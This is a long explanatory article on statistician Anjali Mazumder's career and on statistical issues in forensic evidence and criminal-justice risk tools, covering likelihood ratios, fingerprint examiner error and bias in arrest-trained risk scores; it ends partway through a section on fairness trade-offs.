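# Anjali Mazumder on algorithms and AI in policing and criminal justice

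## Anjali Mazumder's work and the public record of her views

Anjali Mazumder is a statistician who studies the data that police forces, courts and other public bodies use to make decisions about people. She established the AI and Human Rights theme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, and worked for the Forensic Science Service earlier in her career. Her subjects include the reliability of fingerprint comparison, bias in justice data and the use of data science against modern slavery.

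Mazumder's work bears on tools that turn recorded data into a score, match, map or alert for use in a justice decision, whether or not they involve machine learning. Police in the UK already use AI to extend their surveillance and inform their decisions, according to *AI, human rights and the law*, a programme page from the British law reform charity JUSTICE. Some critics want particular tools banned, while others would allow them under conditions. Mazumder's expertise is easy to document, but her own position on this question is harder to establish because her public record is small and much of it is co-written.

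### Three kinds of data-driven tool

Forensic matching compares a trace from a crime scene with samples from known people to see whether they share a source. In the UK, a fingerprint examiner can run a mark through the national database, IDENT1. The software lists the closest candidates, and the examiner compares each with the mark and makes the final judgement. The Forensic Science Regulator, the official who sets quality standards for forensic work in England and Wales, takes advice on this work from a Fingerprint Quality Standards Specialist Group. The group met in Birmingham in March 2026, after a long interval and several changes of membership, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *FQSSG Meeting Minutes 17 March 2026* (2026).

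Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where offences will occur or who will commit them. Kent Police used PredPol, a commercial product, from 2013 to 2018. The software used the type, place and time of recorded crimes to estimate where the risk was highest, and marked those areas as small boxes on a map, which officers patrolled.

A risk assessment instrument scores how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss court. Durham Constabulary developed one, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, with researchers at the University of Cambridge. It sorted people in custody into low, moderate and high risk of offending over the next two years, and was meant to help custody officers decide whom to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. JUSTICE reports that some judges abroad already use AI to calculate the risk of reoffending; in the UK, judges have begun to use it for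 writing judgments.

Researchers can test some of these tools far better than others. They can give fingerprint examiners pairs of prints whose origin they know for certain, and count the false matches. They can't test crime forecasts as cleanly, because the forecasts' users see only recorded crime, and police tend to record more crime in the areas a forecast sends them to patrol. Risk scores have a related weakness, since developers usually check them against later arrests or convictions, which are a proxy for offending that nobody can observe. Mazumder's technical work on fingerprints belongs to matching, where the tests are cleanest, while much of the public dispute is about forecasts and scores.

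### Career

Mazumder holds two master's degrees from the University of Toronto, one in statistics and one in measurement and evaluation, and a doctorate in statistics from Oxford. Measurement and evaluation is the discipline behind educational testing, which infers a person's ability from a set of answers. That training probably shaped much of her later approach to fingerprint examiners, whom she studied much as a test designer studies candidates.

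The World Justice Project, an organisation promoting the rule of law, published a biography of Mazumder for its 2019 forum. The biography lists earlier positions, without dates, at the UK's Medical Research Council, the University of Warwick, the Forensic Science Service and Canada's Institute for Work & Health. The Forensic Science Service, the government-owned company that did much of the laboratory work for police in England and Wales, closed in 2012, so she must have worked there before then.

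In 2012 she joined Canada's National DNA Databank Advisory Committee, which advises the Commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) on how the DNA bank runs and is also meant to help prevent misuse of DNA information. A Senate committee had called for such an independent body in December 1998, and the Act behind it came into force in June 2000, according to the RCMP's *About the National DNA Data Bank Advisory Committee*. Mazumder appears to have still been a member in September 2020, since the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Council nominations for 2020 election* (2020) lists her membership as "2012-", with no end date.

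She appears to have left the committee since. The RCMP's undated *National DNA Data Bank Advisory Committee members* lists nine people, and she is not among them. The list must date from September 2022 or later, because one member has the title King's Counsel, which came back into use only then. The nine members cover law, policing, genetics, bioethics, privacy and human rights, and none has statistics as a stated field.

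By 2019 she was an assistant research professor in the Department of Statistics & Data Science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, with an affiliation to the university's Block Center for Technology and Society. At the same time, she led the work on AI, justice and human rights at the Turing Institute. The 2020 biography does not mention the Carnegie Mellon post, and the last evidence of it is from 2019.

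Mazumder worked across the Turing Institute's AI, public policy, and defence and security programmes, according to *data science against modern slavery*, an interview with her in DataIQ, a trade publication for data professionals. In 2020, according to the Royal Statistical Society, she also sat on the senior management board of a UK policy and evidence centre on modern slavery and human rights, and on the Forensic Science Regulator's subgroup on fingerprint interpretation. Under its draft terms of reference, which members discussed at a minuted meeting (Forensic Science Regulator, 2020), the subgroup was to prepare guidance on opinion evidence, covering how much a fingerprint finding is worth, whose finger left a mark, and what the person was doing when they left it.

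The Royal Statistical Society is the professional body for British statisticians, and its Council members are its trustees. Mazumder served on the committees of its Statistics & Law and Data Science sections before she stood for Council in 2020, one of nine nominees for seven seats. She won a four-year term from January 2021, according to the society's *Council members elected for 2021*, and stepped down at the end of 2024, according to its *Introducing our new officers and trustees for 2025*.

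The last of her biographies, CDAC Network's *Dr Anjali Mazumder*, is undated, but it describes her as a serving trustee of the Society, so it was probably written between 2021 and 2024. It also lists her as Director of Accountability, Inclusion and Rights at the Turing Institute, visiting faculty at the University of Cambridge, and director of Artworthy Systems. These are her most recent known posts, but no source from 2025 or 2026 has turned up to confirm that she still holds any of them.

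Mazumder has spent much of her career inside or close to the bodies that produce, store or regulate forensic evidence, so she has an informed view of how it is made. This background may also incline her to repair a tool that an outside critic would reject, though her job history is weak evidence of her opinions.

### Research aims

The fullest account of Mazumder's aims in criminal justice is the 2019 biography from the World Justice Project. It is written in the third person, so it counts as a description of her research, not a statement by her. The first aim it lists is to build coherent decision support from complex, disparate and sparse data. In a burglary inquiry, for example, investigators may have half a fingerprint, a phone record and a witness who saw a man in a dark coat. Each item comes from a different source and can be wrong in different ways, and none is enough to settle the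 matter alone.

Her main tool for this is the probabilistic graphical model, which combines a diagram with a set of probabilities. Each node stands for an uncertain fact, such as whether the suspect touched the window or whether the examiner reports a match, and a link between two nodes means that the probability of one depends directly on the other. When evidence settles one of these facts, the model uses the rules of probability to update its estimates for the rest.

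The gain comes from the links that the diagram leaves out. In the common version, where every link has a direction and no path leads back to its start, the probability of the whole picture is a product of small pieces, one for each fact given only the facts that point to it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | the facts with links into xᵢ)

A full table of every combination of ten yes-or-no facts needs 1,023 separate probabilities, which no police dataset could supply. If each fact depends directly on at most two others, 35 are enough. These can come from a mix of laboratory studies, case records and expert judgement, which makes the method attractive when data are scarce.

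Leaving out links saves work, but each missing link is an assumption that somebody chose to make. If two witnesses talked to each other before they gave statements and the diagram treats them as independent, the model will count one observation twice and produce a result more certain than the evidence warrants. A court would need to see the diagram and hear the reasons for its shape before it could judge the final number.

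The biography also mentions latent variable models. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody records directly, so the analyst infers it from recorded data, as a teacher infers ability from exam answers. Examples include an examiner's skill and the true rate of offending in a district.

Another aim is to quantify the value of evidence, which forensic statisticians usually express as a likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under a rival one. The biography also lists measuring "bias in databases or datasets used in prediction, inference or decision-making in justice". Bias here means a systematic difference between what the data record and what happened. If officers search people more often in one district, police records will show more drug possession there even if drug use is the same everywhere.

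She also works on causal inference from observational data, for cases where an experiment would be impractical or unethical. Courts cannot, for example, imprison people at random to learn what prison does to them. Anyone who wants to know whether a score or a sentence changed an outcome must therefore often work from records of decisions that judges and officers did not make at random.

A year later, the Royal Statistical Society's 2020 biography still lists causal reasoning and decision support, now explicitly Bayesian, meaning that it updates probabilities as evidence arrives. It no longer lists the value of evidence or bias in justice datasets. It adds combining many sources of data while protecting privacy, security, fairness and transparency, with modern slavery and human trafficking as the examples. People tailor biographies to their readers, so this may reflect the audience as much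 as a change of direction, but it does fit the Alan Turing Institute's wider programme. The institute's job advertisement for a *Research Assistant, Data Sharing for Human Rights Applications* describes work on AI and human rights that brings participatory methods and algorithmic accountability into every stage from data collection to deployment.

None of these aims is a policy on policing tools. Mazumder's stated programme would be useful to a police force whether, after learning how biased its arrest data are, it decided to correct for the bias or to stop forecasting because the data are unfit for it.

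### Her public statements

Mazumder's public record consists of research papers, talks, an interview and the biographies. She wrote most of the papers with others. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019), which she wrote with the statisticians Amanda Luby and Brian Junker, examines how fingerprint examiners reach decisions. She was also one of seven members of the steering committee behind Bliss, Briers and colleagues' *CCC/Code 8.7* (2021), a research agenda for using AI against modern slavery. Joint authorship commits her to a paper's text but doesn't show which sentences or emphases are hers.

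Mazumder speaks for herself most plainly in an interview with DataIQ, which is about exploitation rather than policing in general. Even there she describes a team's work: "Generally we are looking at modelling pathways of exploitation". She has also given a seminar on statistical bias, a subject closer to the data behind predictive policing.

On 1 May 2019, Mazumder spoke at the World Justice Forum in The Hague, in a 90-minute working session titled "Algorithms in Justice and Justice in Algorithms: Fairness to Whom?" The Turing Institute organised it with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation based in Washington. The other speakers were Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology; Jens-Henrik Jeppesen, who directed European affairs for the Center; and Florian Ostmann, a policy fellow at the Turing Institute.

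The World Justice Project's *Working Session Summaries* list the fairness session's time, organisers and speakers, but not what anyone said. Other sessions are better documented. The project's online programme for the same forum has a full paragraph on a session about AI in the justice sector with speakers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The paragraph even covers the company's road map for adopting the technology. The only evidence of Mazumder's views from the fairness session is her place on the panel and the question in the session's title. Either a defender or an opponent of risk scores could ask that question.

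Searches under her name have found no Turing Institute post about her views on policing tools and no submission by her to a Royal Statistical Society consultation. No parliamentary evidence from her is known either, though a submission could have been missed in the large committee archives. Another member of the institute, David Leslie, its director of ethics and responsible innovation research, gave evidence on AI regulation to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 2 July 2025, according to the transcript of *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

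## Statistical evidence in court and the reliability of expert matches

Mazumder's most detailed writing is about forensic evidence. Her doctoral thesis at Oxford was on DNA identification, and her two papers with Luby and Junker are about fingerprint examiners. A court that hears of a DNA or fingerprint match has to decide how much the match proves, and the likelihood ratio is meant to measure this.

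### What a match is worth

Suppose a DNA profile from a crime scene matches a suspect, and 1 person in 10,000 has that profile. If the suspect left the DNA, the probability of a match was 1, barring laboratory mistakes. If somebody else left it, the probability that the suspect would match was 1 in 10,000. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 10,000.

A juror may hear that a person who is not the source would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, and wrongly conclude that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody else was the source. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

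Counting people shows how far apart those two chances can be. Say that 100,000 other people could have left the DNA and nothing else points to the suspect. About 10 of them will have the same profile by coincidence. The suspect makes 11, and only one of the 11 is the source, so the match alone gives roughly a 1 in 11 chance, or 9%, that it is the suspect. The statistical geneticist Balding (2016), in *Evaluating DNA evidence*, teaches this kind of calculation as the "island" problem. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

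odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

1/10 = 1/100,000 × 10,000

A defence lawyer can make the opposite mistake by calling the match worthless because 10 other people share it, even though it narrows the possible sources from 100,001 people to 11. If evidence such as phone records had already reduced the other possible sources to 100, the match would give odds of 100 to 1 that the suspect left the DNA. Even that would not prove guilt, since the suspect may have had an innocent reason to be there.

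Laboratory mistakes limit how high the likelihood ratio can be. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 1,000 comparisons between different people, the chance of a false match rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and the ratio drops from 10,000 to about 900. Even with a profile as rare as one in a billion, the ratio would be only about 1,000.

### Choosing which DNA tests to run

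Mazumder's early research deals with the stage before this, when investigators choose their tests. In *Informativeness of genetic markers for forensic inference* (2008), Steffen Lauritzen, a statistician then at Oxford, and Mazumder defined a measure of how much a genetic marker helps to answer a forensic question, such as who a child's father is. A genetic marker is a place in the genome where people differ.

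The measure comes from information theory, which usually measures uncertainty in bits. A paternity question at even odds has one bit of uncertainty. A test that will leave the man either 99% or 1% likely to be the father removes about 0.92 of that bit, while one that will leave him either 80% or 20% likely removes only about 0.28. An investigator can calculate this before paying for either test.

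Earlier measures did not account for several sources of genetic variation, including mutation and silent alleles (variants that a test fails to detect). Lauritzen and Mazumder found that markers became less informative when they allowed for these sources, and that the markers' ranking could change.

Mazumder's thesis, *Planning in Forensic DNA Identification Using Probabilistic Expert Systems* (2010), used the measure to decide how many people to test, which people to test, and which markers to use. Its expert systems are a form of the graphical models described earlier. A later abstract by Mazumder and Lauritzen, *Information-Theoretic Value of Evidence Analysis Using Probabilistic Expert Systems*, extended the approach to cases with several types of evidence and proposed random sampling where exact calculation would take too long.

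According to *Choosing supplementary markers in forensic casework* (2014), standard markers settle the great majority of DNA identifications within families, but some results stay ambiguous and require extra markers. Mazumder's method helps investigators spend a testing budget well, but it does not address how to explain the result to a jury.

### Fingerprint examiners and the pooled error rate

Fingerprint examiners report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result, usually without a probability such as 1 in 10,000, and the court has to judge how often such reports are wrong. In *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, Luby, Mazumder and Junker argue that a single error rate for all examiners is a poor guide.

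They start from the fact that the final decision is still one person's judgement, even where software has automated other parts of the work. Examiners choose which ridge details to compare, and each has a personal threshold for how much agreement is enough. Marks also vary, from clear impressions to smudges. A pooled error rate averages over these differences, so a rate of 1% could mean that every examiner errs once in 100 comparisons, or that one examiner in ten errs once in ten and the rest never do.

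Routine proficiency tests can't distinguish these cases. In a typical commercial test in the US, 300 to 500 people answer 11 or 12 questions, and the vast majority get everything right. The scores generally don't separate experts from non-experts. Harder tests do. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* presents data in which fingerprint experts were right 83% of the time and novices 59%.

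Luby, Mazumder and Junker used the FBI's 2011 Black Box study, in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same source. The pooled false-positive rate (different-source pairs declared a match) was 0.1%, and the false-negative rate (same-source pairs declared different) was 7.5%. A table in the 2019 preprint gives the false-positive rate as 0.17%, probably because the two figures differ in whether they count inconclusive answers in the total.

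A study of this kind can also yield a likelihood ratio. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* gives the ratio for any reported decision as the share of same-source pairs that receive it divided by the share of different-source pairs that do. The pooled error rates are not enough to calculate this, because examiners left many pairs inconclusive. A false-negative rate of 7.5%, for example, does not mean that they identified the other 92.5% of same-source pairs. If two examiners wrongly identify the same share of different-source pairs, the one who identifies fewer same-source pairs has the lower ratio for an identification. The rates also may not apply to real casework, which has safeguards that the study left out.

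Pooled rates also depend heavily on the design of the test. In *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, Kellman and colleagues (2014) gave examiners three minutes per pair of prints and no inconclusive option. The examiners had a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 14%, but more than half of the pairs produced no errors at all. Kellman and colleagues warned against reading their data as an error rate for the profession.

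### Separating skill from difficulty

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates a person's skill and a task's difficulty together. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each examiner a skill, θ, and each pair of prints a difficulty, b, on the same scale:

P(correct) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

An examiner with θ = 2 has an 88% chance of being right on a pair with b = 0, because exp(2) is about 7.39 and 7.39/8.39 is 0.88. On a harder pair, with b = 2, θ − b is zero and the chance falls to 50%. Both θ and b are latent variables that the model infers from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so examiners who happened to receive hard pairs are not rated as less able than they are.

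When the three statisticians fitted this model to the Black Box data, examiners with almost the same raw score, between 94% and 96%, differed substantially in estimated skill. The overall results were still largely consistent with an ordinary error-rate analysis, but the model also allows a fair comparison between examiners who saw different prints.

The skill estimate treats a false identification and a false exclusion as equally bad, which is a drawback in court because a false identification can help convict an innocent person. One examiner who had made a false identification still received a fairly high estimate because they had made few false exclusions.

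The Black Box examiners also rated the difficulty of each pair. Some tended to give higher difficulty ratings than others, and this tendency showed no relation to their estimated skill. As a group, they overestimated the difficulty of middling pairs and underestimated that of the easiest and hardest. A court should therefore be careful with an examiner's assurance that a comparison was easy.

### Inconclusive answers and missing answer keys

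The Rasch analysis treated the 4,907 inconclusive answers among the 17,121 responses as missing. An item response tree includes them by treating "inconclusive" as a decision of its own and splitting each comparison into steps. The examiner first decides whether the mark is good enough to use, then whether the pair contains enough information, then whether it looks more like a match or a non-match, and finally whether the evidence is strong enough to commit to that answer. Each step has its own Rasch equation, in which θ now stands for the examiner's tendency to decide one way or the other.

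Most examiners gave 20 to 40 inconclusive answers and 15 to 35 verdicts that a mark had no value, but some gave as few as 5 or as many as 60. Examiners still differed substantially after the model accounted for the pairs each had seen. The prints seemed to matter even more, since their estimated effects covered a wider range than the examiners'.

The tree can also identify unusual decisions. One examiner called a pair inconclusive but close to a match, although the prints came from different sources. Based on that examiner's habits and other people's answers on the same pair, the model estimated a 78% chance of an exclusion and a 20% chance of the answer the examiner gave. A supervisor might want to discuss such a case. Luby, Mazumder and Junker recommend feedback on mistaken "no value" and "inconclusive" decisions as well as on false matches, because an examiner who discards a usable mark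 may let a guilty person go free.

Feedback requires a right answer, however, and knowing who left a mark doesn't establish whether it was clear enough to judge. Cultural consensus models are designed for tests without an answer key. They infer the key from the answers of people who share some expertise, and also estimate each person's competence and where each person draws the line between categories. In the fingerprint version, every pair of prints has a position on a scale from no value through inconclusive to conclusive.

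The team compared five ways of building an answer key: three consensus models, a response tree and a count of the most common answer. At least one key differed from the others on 48 of the 744 pairs. For one of these pairs, the original consensus model gave "no value" as the right answer even though eight examiners had correctly excluded the pair. The team preferred the tree, which fitted the data better and does not force the answers into a single order. All these keys reflect what examiners tend to decide, so they would include any mistake that the whole profession tends to make.

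### How well the argument holds up

The FBI could not release the prints or the examiners' backgrounds for privacy reasons, so the models can identify difficult pairs of prints and cautious examiners, but not the reasons for the difficulty or caution. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2021), in *Psychometrics For Forensic Fingerprint Comparisons*, add that forensic comparisons, unlike school exams, have no answer keys. Skill estimated in a controlled study may not carry over to real cases, and the team left this question to future research.

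Other research supports their central claim. In *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*, Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) found that examiners' individual thresholds are measurable and differ substantially, and that a few examiners have much higher error rates than most. The FBI Laboratory funded the research, and several of the researchers had worked on the original Black Box study, so they had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a pooled error rate.

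Fingerprint examiners also sometimes change their own decisions when they see the same prints again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners, each on 25 pairs they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications, 90.1% of their exclusions and 68% of their inconclusive answers. Most of the identifications and exclusions that changed became inconclusive. A fixed threshold for each examiner can't explain all of these changes.

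The most useful test of the 2020 argument is a follow-up, *A method for quantifying individual decision thresholds of latent print examiners* (Luby, 2023), which used a simpler tree and added a software measure of print quality. It narrows the argument by finding that examiners largely agreed once they reached a conclusion, and differed mainly over whether a mark was usable and whether to commit to an answer.

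Luby's model wrongly predicted 10.6% of examiners' decisions about whether a mark had value, compared with 14% for a simpler model from Hicklin and colleagues. Their error rates for identifications, 8.3% for Luby's model and 18% for the simpler one, are not directly comparable because the simpler model predicted which same-source pairs examiners would identify, while Luby's predicted only whether a conclusive answer would be correct.

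The model was worst at predicting errors. Its 95% prediction intervals contained the true number of inconclusive answers for every examiner, but the true number of errors for only 75% of examiners. Luby suggests that skill and difficulty may not fully explain mistakes. The study also contained just six false identifications among 169 examiners, too few to model separately from false exclusions. Six is also too few to estimate how likely a particular examiner was to make a false identification on a particular print, which is what a defendant facing a fingerprint identification needs to know. The 2020 paper gives good reasons to distrust the pooled rate, but it doesn't provide a better figure for false identifications.

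Even a reliable figure for one examiner could go out of date, because the examiner's threshold for declaring an identification can move. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, shows that a small shift can greatly change how much an identification is worth as evidence. For example, an examiner who declares an identification for 60% of same-source pairs and 0.1% of different-source pairs has a likelihood ratio of 600. If the examiner then hears that the suspect has confessed and lowers the threshold slightly, those rates might rise to 65% and 0.3%. The ratio would fall to about 217, and the examiner's report would not show the change.

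### Whether a court should hear a single likelihood ratio

Most specialists in forensic statistics want experts to report likelihood ratios, according to *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, which lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the supporters. Part of the appeal is that the expert gives only the ratio and leaves the rest of the evidence to the court. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"* explains that the odds before the match depend on alibis, witnesses and everything else in the case, which are outside a scientist's expertise.

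In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue that Bayesian theory does not support jurors multiplying their own prior odds by an expert's likelihood ratio. They point out that in Bayes' rule the prior odds and the likelihood ratio belong to the same person, because the ratio depends on which alternative explanations that person takes seriously and which statistical model they trust.

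They use a case about broken glass to show how much the choice of model can matter. The data were ten measurements of how strongly a window's glass bends light, five measurements of fragments found on a suspect, and a survey of 2,269 glass samples. Three ways of smoothing the survey data gave likelihood ratios of 196, 184 and 72. For a juror who began with odds of 1 to 100 that the fragments came from the window, a ratio of 196 would raise the probability to 66%, and a ratio of 72 would raise it to only 42%.

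Their second example is closer to the software that police use. They used an automatic matching program to compare simulated fingerprints, and the highest score in 100,000 comparisons between different fingers was 36. For a score of 37, the data gave a lower limit on the likelihood ratio but no upper limit. An expert who reported a single ratio for that score would be relying on an assumption about scores that nobody had observed.

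Lund and Iyer would still let experts use likelihood ratios, provided the experts also show the range of values that other reasonable models would give. They accept that this range may be narrow enough to ignore for a good DNA sample from one or a few people.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) reply in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* that nobody wants to impose an expert's likelihood ratio on a court. They say current best practice is to present the ratio with its basis, which lawyers can then challenge. They also reject the idea that experts should give a ratio only where they have adequate data. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) published a separate critical commentary on the original paper.

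Lund and Iyer have the stronger argument about ranges. Even if an expert explained every assumption behind the figure of 196, the jury would not learn that another reasonable analysis gives 72. But their critics are right to worry about what experts would offer instead of a number. In one example from *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, most face examiners reported "strong support" for a pair whose calculated ratio was about 27. On the European scale, that phrase is reserved for ratios between 10,000 and 1,000,000.

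Mazumder has made no known statement on this dispute, and her committee work for the Royal Statistical Society does not commit her to the Society's view. Her fingerprint papers are relevant to a later version of the argument, in which Lund and Iyer (2022) describe how a consistent Bayesian juror would respond to an expert's opinion. The juror would treat the opinion as one more piece of evidence and ask how often this examiner reports an identification on prints like these, both when they share a source and when they don't. Item response models can help answer part of that question, but answering the rest would require data with far more than six false identifications.

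## Bias in crime data and in the predictions made from it

Nobody has a full list of who committed which crimes, so crime data are harder to check than fingerprint decisions. Mazumder dealt with part of this problem on 16 June 2021, in a seminar with Alex Hepburn and Malvika Sharan for a Bristol group on inclusive research practices. The seminar was about personal data in general, and its examples included the chance that someone will commit a crime and the chance that they will develop diabetes. Mazumder, Hepburn and Sharan (2021) write in their abstract that "a single number in itself is not biased", and that bias enters when people generate, interpret and use it.

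The claim fits how statisticians use the word "bias", because a single wrong estimate is not enough to tell whether the method behind it is systematically wrong. To judge a reoffending score of 7 out of 10, a court would need to know where it came from, what it means and what will happen to the person who received it.

### How a score is generated

Developers want to predict offending, but they usually have to train their models on arrests or convictions. In a hypothetical town, two groups of 1,000 people each contain 100 offenders. Police catch half of the offenders in the first group and a quarter in the second, so they record 50 arrests in the first and 25 in the second. A model trained on these records will predict a risk of 5% for the first group and 2.5% for the second, although the true figure is 10% for both. If police keep catching the same proportions, next year's arrests will match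 the predictions and the model will look accurate.

Uneven policing also changes what a criminal record means. At the same catch rates, two arrests suggest about four offences by someone in the first group and about eight by someone in the second. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It’s COMPASlicated*, quote the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. In her experience, three arrests suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city, but that a white man was "really bad news".

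Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated how much this matters for real tools in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. Two of them worked at the Alan Turing Institute, though Mazumder was not part of the team. They drew a random sample of 10,000 people from arrest records in Harris County, Texas, and calculated four risk scores for each. They then compared Black and White people of the same sex and broad age band, with similar arrest records, and found small gaps.

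Next they estimated the offences that had not led to an arrest. They took arrest rates by age, sex and race from two national surveys, one that asks people about their own drug use and drink-driving and one that asks victims about crimes against them. The calculation starts from a simple formula:

offences = arrests ÷ arrest rate

In the hypothetical town, this gives 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 for one group and 25 ÷ 0.25 = 100 for the other. The team assigned the missing offences at random within each demographic group, with people who had more arrests having a higher chance of being assigned one. They then compared people with similar totals of offences instead of similar arrest records.

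| Risk score | Black–White gap, matched on arrests | Black–White gap, matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest (US) | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest (US) | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (US) | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale 3 (England and Wales) | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The gaps are measured in percentage points of each score's range, and Black people scored higher throughout. A gap of 7.1 percentage points is about a third of a point on a scale from 1 to 6. That will make no difference to many people, but it could move someone near a threshold into a higher category.

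The direction of this result is unsurprising, because the surveys had already shown higher arrest rates for Black men who committed drug and drink-driving offences. The study adds an estimate of the gap's size, which depends on assumptions. For the figures in the table, the team assigned every estimated offence to people who already had an arrest record and applied national arrest rates to one Texas county. The gaps stayed fairly stable when the team assigned fewer offences to this group or gave past arrests more weight, but roughly doubled when it multiplied Black people's arrest rates by five. The team did not test a smaller racial difference in arrest rates, so the study provides less evidence about how small the true gap might be.

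The gaps between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White people did not grow in the same way. The estimates of these gaps were much less stable, partly because the victim survey included too few Hispanic people to give reliable arrest rates.

Predicting only violent crime may reduce the problem, according to *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a working group of academics and police staff that met in Oxford. Zilka and colleagues found a smaller gap for new violent arrests than for new arrests of any kind, but it was still 4.7 points. Bao and colleagues also cite research in which arrest rates for violent crime varied by race.

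Adding data to a model can make it worse at predicting crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) considers two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. A model that includes the area will correctly predict more arrests for that person, which may wrongly suggest that they will commit more crime. The researchers illustrated the problem with 25,918 real felony cases and simulated reoffending. Leaving out the area improves predictions of crime if where people live has little to do with whether they offend, but developers usually can't check that assumption.

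Few researchers have directly measured the harm this bias causes. Most tests for racial bias in risk assessment tools treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, according to Neil and Zanger-Tishler's 2024 review, *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*.

Researchers can avoid relying on arrest data by asking people what offences they have committed. *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Justice*, the abstract of a talk at Oxford by the criminologist Charles Loeffler (2025), compares models trained and tested on law enforcement data with models trained on self-reported offending. It reports that conventional tools had limited ability to predict self-reported offending. They could not reliably separate people with substantially different levels of self-reported risk, or group together people with similar levels. Loeffler concludes that algorithms trained on conventional data are "not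 fit for purpose" and, if others replicate the finding, should not inform decisions about public safety.

This is a stronger conclusion than Zilka and colleagues reached, because it challenges the scores' validity for everyone, not only their fairness between groups. It also has less published support. The abstract gives no sample size or error rates, and no full paper or replication has been found. Self-reports are also only a proxy for offending, because people forget or hide offences, and some groups may be more candid than others.

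Old data are a separate source of bias. Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models* describes research in which tools trained on data from one birth cohort vastly overestimated the chance of arrest for a slightly younger one. This error would occur even if arrest records reflected offending perfectly.

### What a score means, and to whom it is fair

Judges and police officers often see a category such as "high risk" instead of a probability. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool. All of these figures are below 50%, so a judge who takes the label to mean "more likely than not" would be wrong.

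Such misreadings matter most when the predicted crime is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use widely. For violent reoffending, it puts the likelihood ratio of a high score at 4.3. In the Florida data, where 17.3% of people reoffended violently by a broad definition, 47% of those with high scores did so. If the overall rate were 3%, closer to the usual rate of rearrest for violent felonies before trial, and the likelihood ratio stayed the same, only 12% of those with high scores would reoffend violently. A court that detained everyone with a high score would then hold eight or nine people for each offence it prevented.

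The best-known dispute about fairness also concerns COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. For violent reoffending, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives false-positive rates of 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that such a difference arises naturally when an unbiased score is applied to groups with different reoffending rates.

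A second hypothetical shows how both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in group A are arrested again within two years, compared with 300 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, a tool flags 70% of the people who are arrested again, and 70% of the people it flags are arrested again. A flagged person is therefore equally likely to be arrested again in either group.

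In group A, the tool flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly. The group has 500 people with no new arrest, so the false-positive rate is 150 out of 500, or 30%. In group B, the tool flags 300 people, 90 of them wrongly, and 700 people have no new arrest, so the rate is about 13%. A person with no new arrest is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general rule in 2017:

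false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people with a new arrest. FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool missed. If groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ unless the tool makes no mistakes.

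A similar conflict affects calibration, which requires each score to correspond to the same probability in every group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%. With one threshold for everyone, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false-positive rate (26.7% versus 9.3%) and a lower false-negative rate (28.2% versus 52.6%).

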